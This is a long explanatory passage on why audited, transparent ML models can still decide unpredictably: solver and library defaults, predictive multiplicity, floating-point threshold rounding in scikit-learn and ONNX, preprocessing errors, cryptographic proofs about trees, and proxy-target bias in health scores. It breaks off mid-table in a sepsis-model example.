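A solver usually stops when further steps would barely reduce the training error. The training error here is 2 ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), and the size of its slope is 2/(1 + eʷ). A solver that stops once the slope is below a tolerance of 0.02 can stop at w = 4.6, while one with a tolerance of 0.0001 has to continue to 9.9. The documentation of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* gives a default tolerance of 0.0001 and a default cap of 100 iterations. The fitted model also stores the number of iterations, so an auditor can check whether the solver reached the cap.

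The same thing happens whenever a straight boundary separates the training classes perfectly, because doubling all the coefficients then makes every recorded outcome more probable. With several features, two solvers may also stop at coefficients in different proportions, which gives different boundaries and changes some decisions at a cut-off of 0.5.

Duplicated features cause another kind of ambiguity. Suppose a lender has two income figures, one from the application form and one from the tax office, and they agree for every past applicant. If the best total coefficient for income is 4, the coefficient pairs (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all fit the training data equally well. For a new applicant whose figures are 1 and −1 on a standardised scale, the three pairs contribute 4, −4 and 0 points to the score, respectively.

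### How a penalty restores a single answer

A *penalty* is an amount added to the training error that grows with the size of the coefficients. A quadratic penalty adds w²/(2C), where a smaller C means a stronger penalty. With C = 1, the total error in the two-point example is lowest where w = 2/(1 + eʷ), which gives w ≈ 0.67 and a probability of 0.66 at x = 1. Every solver approaches this value if it runs for long enough. More generally, the error of logistic regression never curves downwards and a quadratic penalty always curves upwards, so their sum has exactly one lowest point.

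The penalty also determines how the coefficient is divided between the duplicated income figures. An even split gives a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8, compared with 4² + 0² = 16 for using only one figure. Under a penalty on absolute values, known as the *lasso*, the two versions remain tied because both have a penalty of 4.

This single answer depends on the units of the features. If someone records the two points as −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1, training with C = 1 gives a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.66. A coefficient one tenth the size then has the same effect on the score but incurs a much smaller penalty.

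### Defaults that differ between libraries

Scikit-learn applies a quadratic penalty to logistic regression by default, with C = 1, and setting C to infinity removes it. In a discussion on scikit-learn's GitHub page, one user wrote that people coming from other libraries would not expect a default penalty. Another had switched to the library statsmodels to fit logistic regression without one. "Logistic regression" can therefore mean a method that gives a probability of 0.66 on the two-point data or one that has no finite answer.

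Libraries also express the strength of the penalty differently. Herbold and Tunkel found that scikit-learn's logistic regression takes an inverse strength, equal to 1/(2α), while the other implementations they matched with it take α itself. Copying a number from one program to another can therefore turn a weak penalty into a strong one. This is what happens with the two points if the penalty is w²/(2C) in one program and αw² in the other:

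| Number entered | Probability at x = 1 if the program reads it as C | Probability at x = 1 if the program reads it as α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 84% |
| 1 | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 51% |

A third difference is whether the penalty applies to the intercept. Suppose a lender has records of ten loans, nine of them repaid, and no useful features. Without a penalty on the intercept, the model gives everyone a 90% chance of repaying. One of scikit-learn's solvers, liblinear, treats the intercept as the coefficient of an extra feature and so penalises it. With C = 1, this lowers the chance to 78%. If the lender requires 80%, the choice of solver determines whether it approves every applicant or refuses them all. According to the documentation, users can reduce the effect by increasing the extra feature's value. A value of 10 brings the chance back to 89.8%.

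Liblinear was scikit-learn's default solver until version 0.22, which replaced it with lbfgs. A script that didn't specify a solver could therefore produce a different model after an upgrade, even on the same data. Some solvers also process the data in random order, and according to the documentation, slightly different results on the same data are not uncommon. The suggested remedy is a smaller tolerance, which works only if the training problem has a single solution.

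### Random choices between equally good splits

Tree training has no similar guarantee of a single answer. Scikit-learn's *Decision Trees* guide explains that practical algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose the test that looks best at each node and cannot guarantee the best tree overall. According to its documentation, scikit-learn also shuffles the features at every split and picks at random among equally good tests. Users who want the same tree every time have to fix the *random seed*, the number that starts the sequence of random choices.

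The choice between equally good splits can change decisions. Suppose every past applicant either had both savings and a job, and repaid, or had neither, and defaulted. Testing for savings separates the two groups perfectly, and so does testing for a job. If a new applicant has a job but no savings, the tree that tests for a job approves the loan and the tree that tests for savings refuses it. The two trees are not predictively equivalent, even though they agree on all the training data.

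A tie can also affect accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when exactly one of features A and B is present, feature C is irrelevant, and all eight combinations are equally common. No feature predicts the answer by itself, so A, B and C tie for the first split. If the tree is limited to two levels of tests and the program starts with A or B, it tests the other one next and gets every case right. If it starts with C, it can then test only A or B, not both, and it gets half the cases wrong. A program that breaks the tie at random has a one in three chance of starting with C.

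### The same algorithm in four libraries

Herbold and Tunkel measured how often libraries disagree in practice, to learn whether developers could find bugs by training the same algorithm in two libraries and comparing the results. They used scikit-learn (Python), Weka (Java), Spark MLlib (Scala), and Caret, which gives access to many separate R packages.

Herbold and Tunkel read the documentation to find settings that should make two implementations of an algorithm behave identically. No algorithm had the same defaults in all its implementations. Some settings were fixed in the code, and the documentation often did not give their values. All four libraries offer decision trees, but Herbold and Tunkel could not match any two of the implementations. They came closest with the CART tree algorithm, but Caret did not let users pass on the necessary settings.

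For other algorithms, they matched 87 pairs of implementations and trained each on four datasets. One had 200 artificial cases that followed a clear rule, and another had 200 with random labels. The other two were small, widely used datasets on breast cancer and wine. They used half of each dataset for training and half for testing, and compared each pair's predictions on both halves, which gave 87 × 4 × 2 = 696 comparisons.

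The two implementations classified at least one case differently in 457 comparisons (65.6%). The difference was statistically significant in 67 (9.6%), and Herbold and Tunkel note that chance alone could account for about half of these. Both implementations also gave numerical scores in 432 comparisons. The scores differed by at least 0.001 in 313 (72.4%), and the difference was statistically significant in 141 (32.6%).

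The totals include random forests and neural networks, which involve random choices during training. Simpler methods also disagreed:

| Method | Predicted classes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | equal or almost equal | almost always equal, except on the breast cancer data |
| Logistic regression, quadratic penalty | equal for three implementations, small differences for the rest | equal for the same three, large differences for the rest |
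| Logistic regression, lasso penalty | large differences for Spark MLlib only | different for all |
| Linear support vector machine | never all equal, mostly small differences | none |
| Naive Bayes with bell curves | equal or almost equal | almost always different |
| Nearest neighbours | equal or almost equal | large differences for Weka on most datasets |

The breast cancer result for unpenalised logistic regression may have the same cause as the two-point example. With 30 features and about 285 training cases, a straight boundary can probably separate the classes perfectly, and each solver would then stop at a different point. Herbold and Tunkel did not investigate this. The result for the linear support vector machine is more surprising, because the model has a precise mathematical definition and different solvers should nearly always reach the same optimum.

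Herbold and Tunkel warn that a difference need not be a bug, because two correct programs can return different boundaries that fit the data equally well. In one form of naive Bayes, a single case changed class because one library gave it a score of 0.499 and another 0.501. They suspect several causes, including vague definitions in the literature, hidden settings, and changes that make programs faster or more stable. They could not tell which mattered most without auditing the code of all four libraries.

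There seems to be no full replication, but a narrower study gives some evidence on decision trees. *Randomness control and reproducibility study of random forest algorithm* (2024) compared four random forest packages for R and Python on 920 test cases. In one test, every tree used all the training cases and considered every feature at each split. This should make all the trees in a forest identical, so the test in effect compared single trees, and the packages still disagreed about some cases.

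All these experiments retrained the model in each library. A team that copies the fitted coefficients or rules to the new library avoids the differences caused by retraining, though the new program may still do its arithmetic differently. If the team retrains instead, it has to repeat every exhaustive check. Comparing performance figures can't replace those checks, because libraries can also give different figures. *Machine Learning Evaluation Metric Discrepancies across Programming Languages and Their Components* (2024) reports a task in which some libraries gave −0.03 for R², a common measure of fit, and others gave 0.02.

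### Equally accurate models that decide differently

Even if everyone agreed on the accuracy figure, two models with the same accuracy could treat the same person differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this *predictive multiplicity* and illustrate it with 100 people in four groups of 25. No linear classifier can get more than 75 of them right, and four different ones achieve this:

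| Features | Recorded outcome | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Classifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| second only | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| first only | yes | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| both | no | **yes** | no | no | no |

Each classifier is wrong about a different group (in bold). Switching between any two changes the prediction for 50 people, and each of the 100 people's predictions depends on which classifier the developer chooses. All four are optimal, so better optimisation cannot settle the choice.

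Marx and colleagues define two measures for real data. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. *Discrepancy* is the largest share whose predictions would change by switching to a single competing model. They counted a model as competing if its training error was within one percentage point of the lowest possible. To calculate ambiguity, their program searches for the most accurate linear classifier that gives each person the opposite prediction, one person at a time. If that classifier is accurate enough to count as competing, the person's prediction is ambiguous.

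They applied this to eight American datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, and found ambiguity between 4% and 53%. On the COMPAS arrest data, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. They show two models with the same error rates, 32.7% in training and 33.4% in testing, that make opposite predictions for one person in that dataset. On the same scale, being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points in one model and 10.3 in the other.

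Accuracy limits how often such models can disagree. Whenever two models give different answers to a yes/no question, one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This limit is about 66% on the COMPAS data, but only 5% if the best model is wrong 2% of the time and the other 3%. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) similarly finds that more flexible medical models disagree less about individual patients because they are more accurate. Choosing a simpler but less accurate model may therefore also make individual decisions more arbitrary.

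Ambiguous predictions often affect some groups more than others. In data on violent rearrest, Marx and colleagues found ambiguous predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) examined predicted probabilities of rearrest instead of yes/no predictions and reported ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

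Retraining with different settings can reveal the problem but seriously understate it. Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions on the COMPAS arrest data with different penalties and found ambiguity of only 10% and discrepancy of 7%. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, created artificial data in which the labels of half the cases were effectively random. Training 10,000 decision trees on the same cases, with different settings and seeds, greatly underestimated how unpredictable those labels were. Training just 200 trees on random resamples of the data gave a much better estimate.

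Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act requires information about performance for specific people as well as overall accuracy. They propose that providers report a *conflict ratio* for each person, the share of comparable models that disagree with the majority prediction for that person. It is zero if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In their experiments, a comparable model could be up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, so some of the conflict may come from noticeably worse models.

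### A case with less disagreement

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports more agreement in a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to train scoring sheets with whole-number points. They ran the solver with ten random seeds, stopped each run at a time limit, and collected 78 sheets with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups.

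The points varied widely from sheet to sheet, but all 78 sheets gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people in the test data. On average, the predictions of any two sheets matched for 91% of people. If 78 sheets are each wrong in about 35% of cases, that average could in theory be as low as about 54%. The predictions differed mostly for people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements may have reduced the share of ambiguous predictions, which they found to be 30%. They allowed no negative points, so a worse value on any risk factor could never lower a score, and they kept only sheets with small differences in error rates between groups. But unlike Marx and colleagues, they did not search all possible sheets, so the true share could be higher. Even 30% is well within the range Marx and colleagues reported.

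*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes one way to reduce disagreement between two models. The method finds areas where they disagree substantially and adjusts their predictions there.

Singh and Castillo instead propose giving each prisoner the lowest score from any of the 78 sheets, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with the sheets from the initial training runs, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders from 43% to 28%, but increased the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

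## Does the running program compute the function on paper?

A proof about a model usually treats its inputs, thresholds and coefficients as exact real numbers, but computers round most of them. The usual 64-bit format, *double precision*, keeps about 16 significant digits, and the 32-bit format, *single precision*, keeps about seven. The program that runs the model may also prepare the inputs differently than the proof assumes, or turn the output into a different decision, even if nobody retrains the model.

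### One threshold in two number formats

Neither format can store 0.1 exactly. Double precision comes extremely close, while single precision stores about 0.1000000015. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≤ 0.1, and an applicant's value is 0.1. The answer depends on which numbers the program rounds to single precision:

| Input | Threshold | Is x ≤ 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| double | double | yes |
| single | double | **no** |
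| single | single | yes |

Scikit-learn uses the combination in the second row. Its *_tree.pyx* file accepts only single-precision inputs, while its *_tree.pxd* file defines the thresholds as double precision. Users may not notice, because scikit-learn converts their inputs internally.

This can change decisions on the loan tree from earlier. The tree approves an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of exactly 0.4, but single precision stores 0.4 as about 0.400000006, so scikit-learn would refuse them. Rounding can also help an applicant. Single precision stores both 0.7 and 0.70000001 as about 0.69999999, so if the lender's limit were 0.7, the program would approve someone with an income of 1,000,000 and debts of 700,000.01. This would break the requirement that nobody above the limit gets a loan, even though the tree would provably meet it over the real numbers.

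Exact ties like these arise mainly when someone types in a threshold or rounds it by hand. Training usually puts thresholds halfway between two recorded values. For whole-number features, those halfway points are numbers such as 60.5, which both formats store exactly, though single precision does so only up to about eight million.

### Moving a tree to another program

ONNX is a widely used file format for moving models between programs. Its trees compare two numbers of the same type, as in the third row of the table, while scikit-learn's compare numbers of different types, so a direct copy of a scikit-learn tree can make different decisions. In *Float, double with ONNX* (2019), a developer of the scikit-learn-to-ONNX converter describes assuming that scikit-learn used double precision throughout, and discovering the mixed comparison only by reading the code after other explanations had failed.

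*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* compares the two methods on 40,000 pairs of inputs and thresholds, all within 0.0000004 of 1. The methods gave different results for 5.75% of the pairs. The rate would be far lower on real data, because few inputs lie that close to a threshold.

Rounding each threshold down to the nearest single-precision number fixes this. For example, 0.1 becomes about 0.099999994. No single-precision number lies between the old threshold and the new one, so every rounded input falls on the same side of both. With this change, the two methods agreed on every pair. A verifier can use the same adjustment to prove facts about the tree that scikit-learn runs, if it also rounds the inputs.

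A scaling step before the tree can bring the problem back. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* gives an example built to fail, in which a program scales ten whole-number features and passes them to a tree that predicts a number. Scikit-learn scaled them in double precision and ONNX in single precision, and their predictions differed by up to 191. Once both used the same formats at each step, the largest difference was 0.00002. A tiny change in an input can send it to a different leaf of the tree with a very different value, whereas the same change would move a linear score only slightly.

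Even two programs that use double precision can scale the same input to different values. According to ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler*, the converter replaces division by a number with multiplication by its reciprocal, which is equivalent on paper. In double precision, however, 49 divided by 49 is 1, but 1/49 multiplied by 49 is 0.9999999999999999. A decision tree that tests whether a value is at least 1 would send the two results down different branches.

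Other tree libraries have similar problems. LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library, stores thresholds in double precision, and *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* explains that ONNX could not reproduce its trees exactly when the format allowed only single precision. A developer of the converter wrote in a GitHub discussion in February 2025 that a newer version of the format should fix this. Converters also have to copy the comparison sign. *Fix several numerical precision issues in tree-based models* made the sign a setting in Microsoft's converter Hummingbird, with the options ≤, <, ≥ and >. If a converter wrote "income < 60" instead of "income ≤ 60", everyone with an income of exactly 60 would go down the wrong branch, even with exact arithmetic.

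### Violations of an exact certificate

The certified radius of a linear classifier is exact on paper, but rounding can make the computed radius too large. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin and colleagues search for inputs that take advantage of this:

1. Compute the radius around an input.
2. Move the input by that distance, straight towards the boundary.
3. Try thousands of variations on this move that differ only in the last digits.
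4. Report a violation if the decision changes and the move is no longer than the radius.

The length of the move must also be computed, and ordinary arithmetic may give a result below the true length. Jin and colleagues therefore used a looser test that accepts this result and a stricter one that uses an upper bound on the true length.

They ran the search on random linear classifiers with up to 100 features, testing 10,000 classifiers for each number of features. They also trained 45 linear support vector machines, each to tell two handwritten digits apart, and attacked the test images.

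| | Looser test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Random classifiers, share with a violation | about 50% | about 5% |
| Digit classifiers with at least one violation | 44 of 45 | 11 of 45 |
| Share of images with a violation, worst digit classifier | 23.24% | 0.16% |

The rate reached 50% as the number of features grew. Rounding is about as likely to raise the computed radius as to lower it, so roughly half of all radii come out too large. The 23.24% rate is for the classifier that tells 1s from 5s, and the median across the 45 digit classifiers was only about 2.2%.

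*Rounded interval arithmetic* removes the fault. Like the verifier SAVer, it calculates with ranges, but it always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. Suppose a computer kept only two significant digits while calculating the radius 1/√13, which is about 0.2774. Ordinary rounding gives √13 ≈ 3.6 and then 1/3.6 ≈ 0.28, which is too large. Interval arithmetic puts √13 between 3.6 and 3.7, and the radius between 0.27 and 0.28. The lower end, 0.27, is safe to report. When Jin and colleagues calculated the radii of the random classifiers this way, their search found no violations under either test.

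### Do errors this small matter?

The violations are usually far too small to matter to anyone who relies on the certificate. One image had a computed radius of 333.6087764918925, and the search changed its label with a move of 333.6087764918924. Both are large changes to an image whose pixels run from 0 to 255. A hospital or lender that needed a safe distance of 300 would be no less safe because of this discovery. Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed system that relied on such certificates.

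They warn against subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius, because the error grows with the number of calculations and the size of the numbers. The error reached about 1,000 in an example with inputs of 3.3 billion and very small coefficients, but the radius there is more than 10¹⁶, so the error is less than one part in a trillion of it. A margin proportional to the radius would work better in that example, but it can fail when large numbers in the score cancel out.

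Cancellation can also change a decision directly. Suppose a classifier accepts scores of at least 1, and an applicant's score is 20,000,000 + 1 − 20,000,000. On paper the score is 1 and the applicant passes. Single precision rounds 20,000,001 to 20,000,000, so a program that adds from left to right gets 0 and rejects the applicant, while one that combines the two large numbers first gets 1 and accepts. ONNX's *Discrepencies with GaussianProcessorRegressor* describes a kernel model whose stored numbers differ so much in size that the converted version needs double precision to match the original's predictions.

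For most measurements, a rounding error in the seventh digit is much smaller than the measurement error. Rounding matters more when many people's values fall exactly on a threshold, as may happen with round incomes and ratios, or when someone is deliberately looking for a failure.

### Steps before and after the model

The steps that prepare a model's inputs can cause much larger errors than rounding, and the written model often omits them. The loan tree on paper, for example, has no branch for an applicant whose debt ratio is missing, but scikit-learn's trees store an extra instruction at each test to send missing values left or right. An applicant with an income of 50 and no recorded ratio could land in the leaf for ratios up to 0.4 and get a loan, even if the true ratio is 0.6. The proof that the tree never approves anyone above 0.4 doesn't cover this applicant. If the data arrive in a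 compressed table that lists only non-zero values, the program reads a missing ratio as zero, as if the applicant had no debt.

Missing values can also make an explanation wrong. In version 1.7.2 of scikit-learn, the function that makes predictions sends a missing value in the stored direction, but the function that reports an input's path always sends it right. When the stored direction is left, the reported path differs from the one that produced the prediction.

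Converting categories to numeric codes is another hidden step. Suppose a tree approves applicants whose employment code is at most 1, where 0 means employed, 1 self-employed and 2 unemployed. If the live system assigns the codes in a different order, the same tree may approve unemployed applicants and refuse employed ones. In July 2026, scikit-learn's developers added splits on categories to the development version of its trees, but the live system still has to use the same codes as the training program.

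Units and scaling cause similar errors. The loan tree takes income in thousands, so a form that sends 25,000 instead of 25 puts the applicant in the highest income group. If a tree takes scaled values, its output also depends on the scaling constants. Suppose the training data had a mean income of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. An income of 65 becomes (65 − 40)/20 = 1.25, which is above a threshold of 1. If the live system instead uses a mean of 50 from recent applicants, the same income becomes 0.75 and falls below the threshold.

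A program still has to turn the model's output into a decision. On Rudin's scoring sheet, a total of 1 means a 50% risk, so cutoffs of "at least 50%" and "above 50%" give different decisions for everyone with that total. The names of the labels can also change the decision. If two classes tie for the highest probability in a leaf, scikit-learn picks the one that comes first in its sorted list of classes. For a leaf with five good loans and five bad ones, it would choose "approve" over "refuse", but if the labels were "yes" and "no", it would choose "no".

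Scikit-learn's support vector classifier can give a probability that contradicts its own prediction. It predicts "yes" when the score is above zero, but it calculates the probability with a second formula, 1/(1 + e^(As + B)), where s is the score and A and B are constants it learns in a separate step called Platt scaling. If A is −2 and B is 0.5, a score of 0.1 gives a "yes" with a probability of only 43%. The probability reaches 50% at a score of 0.25, so a lender that uses the predicted class and one that uses a 50% cut-off disagree about every applicant who scores between 0 and 0.25.

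The scikit-learn documentation warns about this inconsistency and explains that the program fits the probabilities using five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and scoring the rest. The option may be removed, since the scikit-learn code in August 2026 accepts "deprecated" as one of its settings. While it remains available, checking the sign of the score proves nothing about decisions based on the probability.

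### Code inside a saved model

Developers often save a fitted model as a *pickle*, a file of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Comments in scikit-learn's code describe training a tree on a large server, pickling it and running it on a small device. The instructions in a pickle can call almost any Python function, so loading the file can run code unrelated to the model. A malicious pickle could contain exactly the tree that an auditor approved, along with a command that changes how the program makes predictions. Scikit-learn checks that the tables in a pickled tree have the right format, but this does not stop other code in the file from running.

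An ONNX file normally contains only numbers and a list of standard operations, which makes it safer to open. But converting a model to ONNX brings the rounding problems described above, so an auditor should check the converted file rather than the original model.

### How can an outsider know which model is in use?

An auditor may prove that a tree meets every requirement, but the lender could still run a different tree. If the tree is public, applicants can check by recalculating their own decisions. If the lender wants to keep it secret, cryptography is another way to check.

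The lender first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint computed from the tree and a secret random number. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the tree, and the lender has no practical way of finding a different tree that matches it. The lender can then use a *zero-knowledge proof* to convince someone that a statement about the committed tree is true without revealing anything else about the tree.

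In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020) designed zero-knowledge proofs that a committed decision tree gives a certain output for a certain input, and proofs that it reaches a certain accuracy on a public dataset.

Each node's fingerprint depends on its own test and on the fingerprints of the nodes below it, so the root's fingerprint covers the whole tree. To prove a single prediction, the lender shows in encrypted form that a path leads from the committed root to a leaf, that the applicant's values pass every test along it, and that the leaf has the stated label. Proving accuracy involves many inputs, but the lender has to process the tree's fingerprints only once.

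Zhang and colleagues tested the accuracy proof on a tree with 1,029 nodes and 23 levels, using 5,000 cases with 54 features. Producing the 287-kilobyte proof took 250 seconds. *Paper Review* (2023) reports that checking it took 15.6 seconds. This is slow compared with running the tree, but fast enough for an occasional audit.

The accuracy proof is informative only if the lender commits to a tree before learning the test cases. Otherwise, the lender can build the tree to fit them. Even a tree with high accuracy on 5,000 cases may violate a requirement on other inputs. Checking a requirement at every leaf is also a short calculation, so a similar proof could in principle cover every input, but Zhang and colleagues did not design their proofs for that.

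A lender could show its tree privately to an auditor, who would check every leaf and confirm that the tree matches the public fingerprint. The lender would then attach a proof of prediction to each decision, so applicants would know that the audited tree had produced the output. They would also need to see the input, because the proof starts from the values that enter the tree and doesn't cover errors in scaling or coding. A decision without a proof could still come from any model.

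### Proving how a model was trained

*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a different kind of proof, which covers the training of models in XGBoost, the library behind one of Kumar's earthquake models. It shows that a committed model came from running a known training algorithm, with known settings, on a committed dataset, without revealing the data or the model. The provider therefore can't pass off a hand-made model as a trained one.

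Repeating the whole training inside a cryptographic proof would take an enormous amount of computation, so ZKBoost starts from the finished trees. It sends every training case down each tree to find its leaf and adds up the training statistics from the leaves to the root. It then uses these totals to check that each test was the best one available and that each leaf has the right value. The checks on different trees can run in parallel.

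Ordinary rounding can give different results on different computers, but a proof needs one correct answer to check against. ZKBoost therefore uses whole numbers with a fixed scale. It also turns scores into probabilities using a straight line between −2 and 2 instead of the usual curve. At a score of 1, the line gives 75% instead of 73%, but at a score of 2 it gives practically 100% instead of 88%. In tests, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of standard XGBoost, but the proof applies only to models the provider trained with this modified version.

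Cryptographic proofs have arithmetic problems of their own because their numbers wrap around. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then return to 0. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 with a remainder of 1, which a checker can confirm from 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But 6 × 2 = 12 also counts as 5 in this system, so a dishonest provider could claim that the answer is 6 with no remainder. Real systems use far more numbers, but the same trick could make a poor test look like the best one. ZKBoost prevents it by checking that every number stays within a permitted range, and Melissaris and colleagues report that some earlier systems lacked adequate checks.

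They measured the cost of proving the training of 100 trees of depth 5:

| Dataset | Time, fast local network | Time, long-distance network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 19 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 GB |
| Credit card default | 22 minutes | 38 minutes | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 53 minutes | 93 minutes | 154 GB |

The number of training cases has little effect on how long the proof takes. The credit card dataset is more than 50 times as large as the breast cancer one, but its proof took only about 17% longer. Proof time does, however, rise in proportion to the number of trees.

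A correctly trained model can still break every requirement, as Kumar's unconstrained XGBoost model did. The proof doesn't show that the training data are accurate, although Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining it with proofs about where the data came from. The current version handles only yes/no predictions and doesn't treat missing values specially. The person checking the proof has to take part while it runs, so a regulator cannot pass it on afterward to convince the public.

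## What can a complete check of the model still miss?

A model can still produce bad decisions even if the auditor has the exact fitted model, a program has proved that it meets every written requirement, and the software computes its function correctly. A requirement may be missing or wrong. The developer may have trained the model to predict the wrong quantity, or the people it scores may differ from those in the training data. The features may also mean nothing to a reader.

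### Requirements that nobody wrote

Checking all six leaves of the earlier loan tree proves that it never approves anyone with a debt ratio above 0.4. The same tree approves a 16-year-old with an income of 20 and no debts, because leaf A accepts applicants of any age. Another check of the leaves would reveal this, but only after someone had thought to require that the tree never approve a minor.

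The tree also has no feature for the size of the loan, so an applicant gets the same answer whether they ask for a tenth of their annual income or ten times as much. A limit on the loan relative to income is a sensible requirement, but nobody can state it using only income, debt ratio and age. A program that searches for violations of the written requirements would not notice the missing feature, though someone who knows lending might.

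Such gaps are normal for models trained on examples, because developers use training when they can't write out a full rule for who will repay or who is ill. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of a formal specification among five open safety problems and warns that a model may learn something other than what its designers wanted. It also notes that formally verifying shallow and linear models on simple sensor data avoids the difficulties that images cause. So for many transparent models, it is harder to write the right requirements than to prove that the model meets them.

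### Requirements that conflict

Two reasonable requirements can also be impossible to meet together. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes two popular definitions of fairness. *Equalised odds* means that people with the same actual outcome get each prediction equally often, whatever their group. *Calibration* means that people with the same prediction have each actual outcome equally often, whatever their group.

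Suppose a lender's model refuses 80% of the applicants who would default and 20% of those who would repay, among both men and women, but more of the men would default:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would default, and refused | 40 | 16 |
| Would repay, but refused | 10 | 16 |
| Share of refused applicants who would default | 80% | 50% |

The model satisfies equalised odds but not calibration, since a refusal is much stronger evidence of default for a man than for a woman. The same conflict arose over COMPAS. According to Loftus and colleagues, ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds, and the score's developer replied that it was calibrated. Two later papers proved that no score can satisfy both except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of the predicted outcome in the two groups. Outside those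 cases, proving that a model meets one definition also proves that it fails the other, and mathematics can't settle which definition to use.

### A health score that predicted cost

American health systems use risk scores to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial score, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

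Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on selection. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

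The score did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict medical costs in the following year, as a stand-in for need, and it predicted them about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

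Even a model with one coefficient can have this fault. Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in group 1 but $1,500 in group 2, where people get less treatment, and nobody's health changes. The formula "next year's cost = last year's cost" then predicts cost perfectly, but it gives the same $6,000 score to someone in group 1 with three conditions and someone in group 2 with four. A program can prove that the formula ignores group membership and that higher spending never lowers the score. Neither proof reveals the fault, because the formula contains no information about how spending relates to illness.

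Reading the real score's formula could have given some warning, because the inputs included detailed costs from the previous year. Large weights on those costs might have led readers to ask whether the score measured spending rather than need. Readers would also have seen that race was not an input, which could have falsely reassured them. They could not have learned the size of the gap from the formula, because measuring it requires health records. Readers may also have to learn what a model was trained to predict from its documentation, because that is part of the training recipe.

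In a further experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of input, and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model:

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
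| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model also predicted the other two quantities reasonably well, so there would have been little reason to prefer one based on accuracy figures alone. But the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but their review corrected little of the original score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

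### The same formula in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, which is a logistic regression with a penalty on its coefficients.

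Researchers usually judge such a model by the *area under the curve* (AUC). The curve plots the share of sepsis patients the model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, as the alert threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

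The AUC depends on the patients as well as the formula. Suppose two wards use the same formula, and the sepsis patients in both have the same scores. Other patients on the cancer ward score higher, because cancer and its treatment can cause some of the same signs as sepsis:

| Ward | Scores with sepsis | Scores without sepsis | Pairs ranked correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8, 4 | 6, 3, 1 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
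| Cancer | 8, 4 | 7, 6, 3 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |

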